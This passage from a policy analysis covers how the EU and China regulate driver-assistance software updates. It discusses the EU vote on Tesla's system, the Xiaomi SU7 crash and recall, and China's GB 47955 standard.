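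Customers' data can't yet fill the gap, because the system has been available in Europe only since April and the record up to early December includes very little winter driving. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports that Finland recognised the approval on 10 November. Finnish owners' normal driving during their first winter with the system will therefore also be its first large test on ice. Finland could ask Tesla for a separate count of skids, emergency braking and collisions at low temperatures.

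Critics also said that "Full Self-Driving" could lead buyers to expect a car that needs no supervision. Tesla responded by renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The new name describes the driver's role more accurately, although owners who learned to trust the system under the old name may not change their habits.

Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had shown regulators its disputed safety statistics. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW denied being misled. Both accounts can be true if Tesla presented the disputed statistics but RDW based its decision on other data, as it says it did.

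ETSC asked RDW to publish the evidence that the system improves safety beyond what compulsory functions such as automatic emergency braking already achieve, citing research that found no convincing evidence of such a benefit from assisted driving. RDW replied in its public explanation that it can't always disclose details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold a model's design, but a weaker one to withhold the number of failed test runs. RDW could publish the types of test, the pass marks and the results without revealing how the network works.

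Tesla has since published much of its dossier online, including unfavourable results such as those for emergency braking on European local streets. Outsiders can therefore criticise the evidence, but it doesn't replace RDW's results, because Tesla chose what to measure and how to present it.

ETSC's remaining objection is that the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where the member states vote, meets in private and gives civil society no formal right to speak. Yet approval would oblige the Commission to propose new rules for hands-free driving in towns. ETSC wants public discussions before any vote. It also notes that the EU has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes.

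RDW says the committee's discussions are confidential, and the Article 39 procedure does not require public hearings. National governments can still examine the system themselves, but their checks vary. Belgium's approval relied on the Dutch work and 5,000 kilometres of driving in one car, according to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026). That much driving can reveal problems with local signs, but it provides little information about rare failures.

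### The vote on 15 December

By early December, twelve EU countries allowed the system, counting the Netherlands. EVWire gives the dates of the first recognitions, and later reports add further countries:

| Country | Approval or recognition of the Dutch approval |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10 April 2026 |
| Lithuania | 20 May |
| Estonia | 29 May |
| Denmark | 9 June |
| Belgium | 10 June |
| Slovenia | By early September |
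| Latvia | October |
| Croatia | By early November |
| Finland | 10 November |
| Italy | By early December |

Approval across the EU needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The committee discussed Tesla's application at two earlier meetings without voting. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the draft agenda for the 15 December meeting is the first to mention a possible vote. The organisers had moved the meeting from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December.

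France, once among the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France had asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and a quick response to drivers' feedback. According to EVWire, Sweden signalled in September that it would also vote yes, despite its earlier objections.

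If all twelve countries that allow the system vote yes, along with France, Germany and Sweden, Tesla will have exactly the 15 states it needs. The population requirement could be harder to meet. The ten countries in the table and those three have about 61% of the EU's population, so the vote meets the requirement only if the other two have about 17 million inhabitants between them. Otherwise Tesla also needs the vote of a large country such as Spain or Poland, or the votes of several smaller ones.

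If the vote falls short, the Commission can submit an amended proposal or take the matter to an appeal committee. If the Commission formally refuses approval, the provisional approvals lapse after six months. Article 39 lets countries that recognised a provisional approval keep registering cars built under it before it lapsed. That provision suits a car with a fixed design better than a function that Tesla can add or remove by update. Regulators would have to decide whether existing owners could keep the system or Tesla had to switch it off remotely.

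## China's rules on updates that change driver assistance

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour on a motorway in Anhui province with its Level 2 navigation assistance on. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. According to a log Xiaomi published three days later, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. About a second later the driver took over, braking and steering, but the car hit a concrete barrier. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm was 97 kilometres an hour. All three people in the car died.

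According to the log, the impact came between two and four seconds after the warning. At 116 kilometres an hour, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 113 metres to stop. Without braking, the car covers that distance in 3.5 seconds, so even an alert driver who relied on the warning would have had little or no chance of stopping in time. Xiaomi also said the car's automatic emergency braking did not react to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

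An AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *Xiaomi Recalls 117,000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver-Assistance Safety Risks* (2025) shows driver assistance still on at impact, which contradicts Xiaomi's log. No official investigation report appears to be public, so the detailed sequence of events comes from Xiaomi's own data.

On 19 September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 standard-version SU7s, nearly a third of all those delivered, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. The regulator's notice, translated in Taibo's *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025), describes the defect as "insufficient recognition, warning, or handling of extreme special scenarios" with highway navigation assistance on. This description fits the March crash but doesn't establish that the defect caused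 it. The recalled cars were built up to 30 August, so Xiaomi kept building cars with the defect for five months after the crash.

Xiaomi fixed the cars with an over-the-air update. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 110,000 SU7 Standard Edition EVs, Pushes Autumn OTA Upgrade* (2025) identifies it as HyperOS 1.10.0, a major autumn release that also changed cabin functions. Xiaomi told Notebookcheck (*Xiaomi recalls 117,000 SU7 electric sedans*, 2025) that the update would "ensure optimal system performance, particularly in extreme scenarios". Owners could not learn from either description which scenes the old software had mishandled, or whether the car would now slow earlier at roadworks.

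### Filing or permission

Press accounts differ on what a Chinese carmaker must do before it releases an update that changes driver assistance. Insurance Journal's *China’s EV Automaker Xiaomi to Fix Assisted Driving Issue* (2025) reported that updates related to autonomous driving require regulatory approval, while other accounts mention only a filing. A carmaker can go ahead once it has submitted a filing, but if it needs approval, it has to wait for the regulator's decision.

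The answer is in a joint notice of 25 February 2025 from the industry ministry, which decides which cars may be produced and sold, and the market regulator, which supervises recalls. The ministry's published explanation of the notice (2025) sorts updates by what they change:

| What the update does | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Changes none of the car's registered technical parameters | File the update, then release it |
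| Changes a registered parameter | Obtain a product change permit and file the update before release |
| Concerns automated driving at Level 3 or above | Obtain a permit under the rules for admitting products |
| Removes a safety defect | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars at once. If the fix changes a registered parameter, obtain a change permit before resuming production |

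Insurance Journal's description is therefore correct for automated driving, where the system does the driving. For Level 2, which covers every Chinese driving update described so far, a maker needs permission only if the update changes a registered parameter.

Some of the confusion may come from a meeting on 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after the crash. Ministry officials told nearly 60 representatives of carmakers to test driver assistance fully and not to exaggerate what it can do, according to SMM's *MIIT* (2025). Reuters reported from a transcript that makers could no longer test and improve these systems through updates to customers' cars without approval, but the joint notice is less strict.

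Annex 2 of the notice (2025) lists 40 parameters. They include the cameras and other sensors, the roads and speeds at which each function works, the kinds of object and road sign the car responds to, and the thresholds for detecting an inattentive driver. The two that matter most for a new driving model require the maker to register the main version number of the driving software, which identifies changes to its architecture, and to describe that architecture with diagrams, including the frameworks of the models for perception, planning and decisions.

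A maker that replaces separate perception and planning networks with a VLA would almost certainly change both entries and need a permit. Retraining the same network on new recordings doesn't change the architecture, so a filing is probably enough. These conclusions are inferred from the list, because neither authority has published a ruling on a particular model.

The list has no entry for a model's weights, its training data or how often it fails. A small addition, such as responding to a kind of sign the car used to ignore, may therefore need a permit, while retraining that changes how the car behaves at every junction may not. Still, a written list gives officials something definite to check, whereas UN Regulation 156 requires the maker to judge more generally whether an update affects an approval.

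Makers of cars approved before the notice also had to submit the new parameters and supporting evidence by 1 June 2025, so the authorities should have a baseline to compare later updates against.

### Tests before release and reports afterwards

Annex 1 of the notice (2025) requires makers to test driver assistance thoroughly during development by simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads, and to test its cybersecurity. They must also assess the effects of each update and verify the software's functions and code. The annex sets no minimum distance, pass mark or limit on regressions, so makers could claim to have met it after very different amounts of road testing.

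Before installing an update, the maker must tell the owner its purpose, what will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable, and the owner must agree. However, the maker of a retrained model may not know every change in its behaviour.

After release, the maker must report crashes while driver assistance is in use. Annex 3 of the notice (2025) sets a deadline of 48 hours, or 24 hours if someone is killed or injured or the crash has a major social impact. The report covers the state of the system, the suspected cause and the car's record of software updates. Investigators can use that record to connect a crash to a software version, which NHTSA had trouble doing in its investigation of FSD in glare and fog.

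The annex is less clear about crashes just after a handover. It covers collisions "during use" of the system, whereas NHTSA's rule also covers those in which the system was in use within 30 seconds before impact. If "during use" is read narrowly, a crash like Xiaomi's, in which the driver took over moments before impact, might not have to be reported.

Makers also submit quarterly and annual reports with the number of cars that have driver assistance, and the hours and distance driven with it on. The reports list when the system failed, reached its limits or stopped the car because the driver didn't respond. Chinese officials could use the distances, which NHTSA lacks, to calculate a crash rate for each maker. But the annex doesn't ask for distances by software version, so the quarterly totals can't show whether an update made the cars more dangerous.

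It is hard to judge from outside how well makers comply. The law firm CMS notes in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* that the notice doesn't specify a format for the reports or set penalties of its own. Under the general recall rules, a maker that fails to file required information or a recall plan, and ignores an order to correct this, faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. For a recall the size of Xiaomi's, the maximum fine is less than two yuan a car. Stronger sanctions include fines of up to a million yuan and loss of licence for makers that refuse to cooperate with a defect investigation.

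### When an update counts as a recall

Two technical standards took effect on 1 January 2026. GB 44496, which is mandatory and resembles UN Regulation 156, covers how the maker manages updates and how the car receives and installs them. GB/T 45493, *Requirements of implementation of motor vehicle products recall* (SAMR and SAC, 2025), is a recommended standard that covers recalls carried out through updates.

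GB/T 45493 separates recalls from "technical service activities", which are updates that fix something other than a safety defect. It also covers updates that add functions or improve performance. The maker must assess the risks of the updated car and, if it finds a defect, tell the recall authority. This requirement applies even if the maker calls a new driving model an improvement, but the maker does the assessment itself.

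The filing deadlines leave officials little time. A maker files an ordinary update within the five working days before release, a rule that, read literally, would allow filing the day before. Five days might be enough to check that the paperwork is complete, but not to examine a driving model.

In a recall, the maker must file its plan within five working days of confirming the defect. If an owner still hasn't installed the update after five notices, the car can display a warning. The maker uploads a log of each installation, including the versions before and after, to a platform run by the market regulator. If an installation fails, the car must return to a working version or remain in a safe state.

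The standard also provides for a check on whether the fix worked. The check applies after 50 valid complaints, or after fewer if they come from more than five in every 1,000 cars, which is possible only in recalls of fewer than 10,000 cars. In a recall of 116,887 cars, 50 complaints would be about one per 2,300 cars, so a fairly rare problem could start the check if owners recognised it and complained.

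The standard's suggested test methods suit conventional software better than learned models. In one method, engineers divide possible inputs into groups that the software should treat alike, then test one example from each. If a program compares the car's speed with a limit, one speed below the limit can represent many others. But one example of roadworks at night can't represent the others for a driving model, which may handle one arrangement of cones and fail when the cones are further apart or a lorry's headlights shine behind them. The standard allows makers to test hundreds of variations using other methods, but doesn't require it.

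In August 2025, the market regulator and the industry ministry proposed stricter wording in a draft notice. Under the draft, carmakers could not release an update without filing it, send customers software they had not fully tested, use updates to hide defects, or provide a way to switch off driver monitoring. The regulator would target spot checks and special inspections at companies that update often.

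The consultation closed on 15 September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025) lists the responses as still being processed, and no final version appears to have followed. The February notice already requires filing and thorough testing, but as far as public records show, the explicit ban on releasing undertested versions and the extra checks on companies that update often are still proposals.

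### The mandatory standard from 2027

China will require Level 2 systems to pass specific driving tests under GB 47955, a mandatory standard for combined driver assistance. The industry ministry announced the standard in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars in China now have such systems, and that over 30% of new models can follow a navigation route. A separate standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*.

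The final standard covers three classes of system and requires track tests, road tests and a review of the maker's documents, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). The drafters' explanation from September 2025 is the most detailed public account of these requirements, but the ministry revised the draft and held another consultation in April 2026, so the figures below may differ from those in the final text.

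| Class | Where it may work | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Basic single-lane | Motorways and urban expressways | Keeps the car in one lane |
| Basic multi-lane | Motorways and urban expressways | Also changes lanes when the driver starts the manoeuvre |
| Navigation-assisted | Any roads the maker declares, including city streets | Can also follow a route, change lanes by itself and handle junctions |

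Li Auto's and XPeng's systems belong to the navigation-assisted class. A system that works on city streets must at least be able to cross junctions and obey traffic lights. Drivers may not set the system to keep exceeding the speed limit by a chosen margin, whereas Tesla's European system still allows a margin of 10%.

The draft has 46 track tests, and a system that works in the dark must repeat 16 of them at night. In most tests, testers set the highest speed the driver can choose. The scenes include an overturned vehicle, a car that cuts in, roadworks, a stationary scooter on a bend and a child crossing at a junction. A further set of tests covers conditions likely to confuse the sensors, such as a vehicle standing at an angle inside a tunnel, or a diversion around roadworks at night, much like the scene of the Xiaomi crash. In the standard roadworks test, a car passes even if only its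 emergency braking prevents the collision.

Each track test needs only one run. If the failure rate is the same in every test, a car that passes all 62 runs could still fail about 5% of the time. Makers also know the scenes in advance and can train their models on them. The tests can stop a system that plainly can't handle roadworks, but not show how often a capable one fails.

A system must complete 72 hours of road tests on each type of road it covers, or 144 hours in total if it covers both motorways and city streets. At an average of 100 kilometres an hour, 72 hours on a motorway comes to 7,200 kilometres, which is enough to reveal frequent mistakes but far too little to measure an accident rate.

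The maker must submit its safety analysis, its criteria for accepting a risk and a summary of its tests. If the evidence includes simulation, the testing body must assess whether the simulation is credible, though the public may never see that assessment. It could be the most important check for makers such as Li Auto, which does nearly all its testing in simulation, because an outsider would examine how well simulated results match real ones.

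**Driver monitoring.** The car must detect both hands off the wheel and eyes off the road. For a driver who keeps looking away, the draft sets these latest times:

| Time since the driver looked away | Response | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Reminder to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 seconds | Stronger reminder | 267 m |
| 13 seconds | Warning to take control immediately | 433 m |
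| 23 seconds | The car begins to bring itself to a stop | 767 m |

These limits are long compared with the few seconds the SU7 driver had. Monitoring can discourage long periods of inattention, but it can't protect a driver who looks down just before the car reaches a closed lane.

After a stop of this kind, or after repeated serious warnings, the system must stay unavailable for at least 30 minutes. The draft forbids hands-free driving, which the UN rules allow on motorways up to 130 kilometres an hour. If the car can't monitor the driver's eyes, for instance because something covers the camera, it must not leave its lane by itself. Drivers must complete training before using the system, and the car identifies them through an account or a biometric check.

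The draft specifies which events the car must record, how it stores the data and how investigators can read them after a crash. The UN rules on driver assistance have no equivalent. Investigators could use these records to establish when a warning sounded and whether the driver or the system was in control, without relying on the manufacturer's account. The public has little besides the manufacturer's account of the Xiaomi crash.

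### Whether the standard reaches cars already sold

Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reports that the new requirements apply to new vehicles. The draft proposed introducing them in stages:

| | All requirements except data recording | All requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Models that apply for approval after the standard takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
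| Models already approved | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

"Models already approved" appears to mean new cars of an existing design, not cars that customers own. The drafters base enforcement on a law that forbids companies to make, sell or import products that don't meet a mandatory standard, and customers' cars have already been sold.

An update could still make an older car subject to GB 47955. Under the joint notice, a car must comply with technical standards after an update, but the official explanation doesn't specify whether these are the standards in force when the car was approved or when it is updated. If the authorities choose the later date, a 2022 car that receives a new driving model in 2028 might need to meet GB 47955. Some older cars may lack the necessary equipment, such as a crash-resistant data recorder, which a software update can't add.

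If cars already sold are exempt from the rules, a maker could send them an AI model that would be illegal in a new car. If they are not exempt, the maker may stop improving them and leave owners with software that it knows has faults. The authorities could avoid both outcomes by applying the driving tests to new AI models on any car and the hardware requirements only to new cars.

### A new driving model for an older car

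Suppose a maker replaces the driving model in its 2022 cars with one of a new design, as Li Auto did in September 2026. The rules in force that month would have applied as follows:

| Step | What the maker does | What is public and what is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Compares the new model with the registered parameters | The list is public. That a new architecture needs a permit is an inference |
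| Risk assessment | Decides whether the old software had a defect and whether the new software creates one | The duty is public, but not the assessment |
| Testing | Tests in simulation, on a track and on roads, and checks cybersecurity | The methods are public. The maker chooses distances and pass marks and rarely publishes them |
| Permit | Sends the ministry the changed parameters and test reports | The duty is public. How closely officials examine a neural network is unknown |
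| Filing | Files the update with both authorities | The deadline is public. The filings appear not to be |
| Consent | Tells owners what will change and asks them to agree | Owners see the notice |
| Monitoring | Reports crashes within 24 or 48 hours and distances every quarter | The duty is public, but not the reports |

Li Auto doesn't appear to have announced whether its update had a change permit or only a filing. Either would have been lawful if the company classified the model correctly. That classification can be disputed, because a maker could describe a smaller student model as a compressed version of an architecture it had already registered. An official would need to compare the diagrams, and perhaps the networks themselves, to decide.

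The permit may also have involved less independent testing than readers might expect. If no national standard covers an item, the maker may test it against its own specification and submit its own report. That exception should cover fewer items in 2027, when GB 47955 introduces national tests for driver assistance. The same update could then need results from an outside laboratory if the standard applies to the car.

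In August 2026, four government departments began a year of inspections to check whether cars match their approved designs. Sinocism's *Four Departments Launch Special Campaign to Improve Production Conformity and Quality* (2026) lists testing institutions among those the inspectors will visit.

### The cost of delay

Carmakers object to prior approval mainly because of the time it would take. GB 47955's drafters, drawing on industry experience, estimated that meeting the standard would take three months to a year, including tests, if only software changed, and about two years if hardware had to be added. XPeng, by comparison, can retrain its large model in five days. If every retrained version needed a permit, the authorities would set the pace of improvement, and customers would wait for fixes that engineers had already finished.

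By the end of 2024, carmakers had reported 4,047 updates to the market regulator, covering an average of about 120,000 cars each, according to 环球网. Officials could not run full track and road tests on every update. Requiring permits for a few updates and filings for the rest is reasonable, as long as the riskiest updates are the ones that need permits. The current list of parameters only partly achieves this, because it follows a model's architecture more closely than its behaviour.

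The objection is weaker for urgent safety fixes. The ministry notes in its explanation that a maker can send these out under the recall rules, and Xiaomi announced its recall and began its update on the same day. But a recall also requires the maker to stop selling the defective cars and publicly admit the defect, so it has a strong reason to present a safety fix as an ordinary improvement.

Regulators are mainly concerned that makers could hide defects by fixing them in ordinary updates instead of recalls. Suppose a maker finds that its cars brake too late for barriers at night and fixes this in an update advertised for smoother lane changes. Owners then don't get the repeated notices that a recall brings, and officials have no reason to check whether the fix worked. In 2024, makers carried out 19 recalls by update, covering 4.07 million cars, or 36% of all cars recalled in China that year.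 Those figures don't include any defects that makers fixed without a recall.

Under the proposed checks on frequent updaters, a maker that moved from monthly to quarterly releases would attract less attention, but the average wait for a finished correction would rise from about two weeks to six. Each release would also combine more changes, making a new fault harder to trace. However, each version would stay on the road longer, giving the maker a better chance of detecting a rise in serious collisions before replacing it.

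### Customers as testers

Chinese carmakers have often given new driving software to groups of volunteers before a general release, as Li Auto did in 2024. Companies can argue that customers drive on more unusual roads than any test fleet does, and that volunteers know the software is new. Regulators can answer that customers have neither a test driver's training nor a second person watching the system, and that other road users haven't agreed to take part in the test.

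China's rules allow some testing after sale. In 2022 the market regulator and four other departments set up a voluntary "sandbox" scheme, in which makers test new technology in approved cars under the regulator's supervision. The departments' announcement (2022) describes it as meant for technology whose risks current science can't easily foresee. The joint notice of 2025 extended the idea to driver assistance. Makers must now send the regulator a plan for further testing after a car is approved, with measures to protect customers and respond to emergencies. The tests normally last no more than 24 months and concentrate on hazards the maker had not identified before.

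The disagreement is therefore about how much a maker has to establish before customers take part. The August 2025 draft would forbid makers to release versions without "sufficient" testing, but it doesn't define the term, so a regulator could ban every early-access programme or accept a few weeks of simulation. GB 47955 will partly clarify the term from 2027, because a navigation system that hits the barriers in the roadworks test clearly hasn't been tested enough. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) predicts that the standard will end a period in which makers competed through claims that nobody had to verify.

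A driving model that passes every track test can still have regressions that appear only when customers drive with it. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring makers to release each new model in stages, with a limit on the size of the first group, a minimum distance driven before the release widens, and a rule for when to stop the release. Neither the published parts of the joint notice nor the drafters' account of GB 47955 contains such a requirement.
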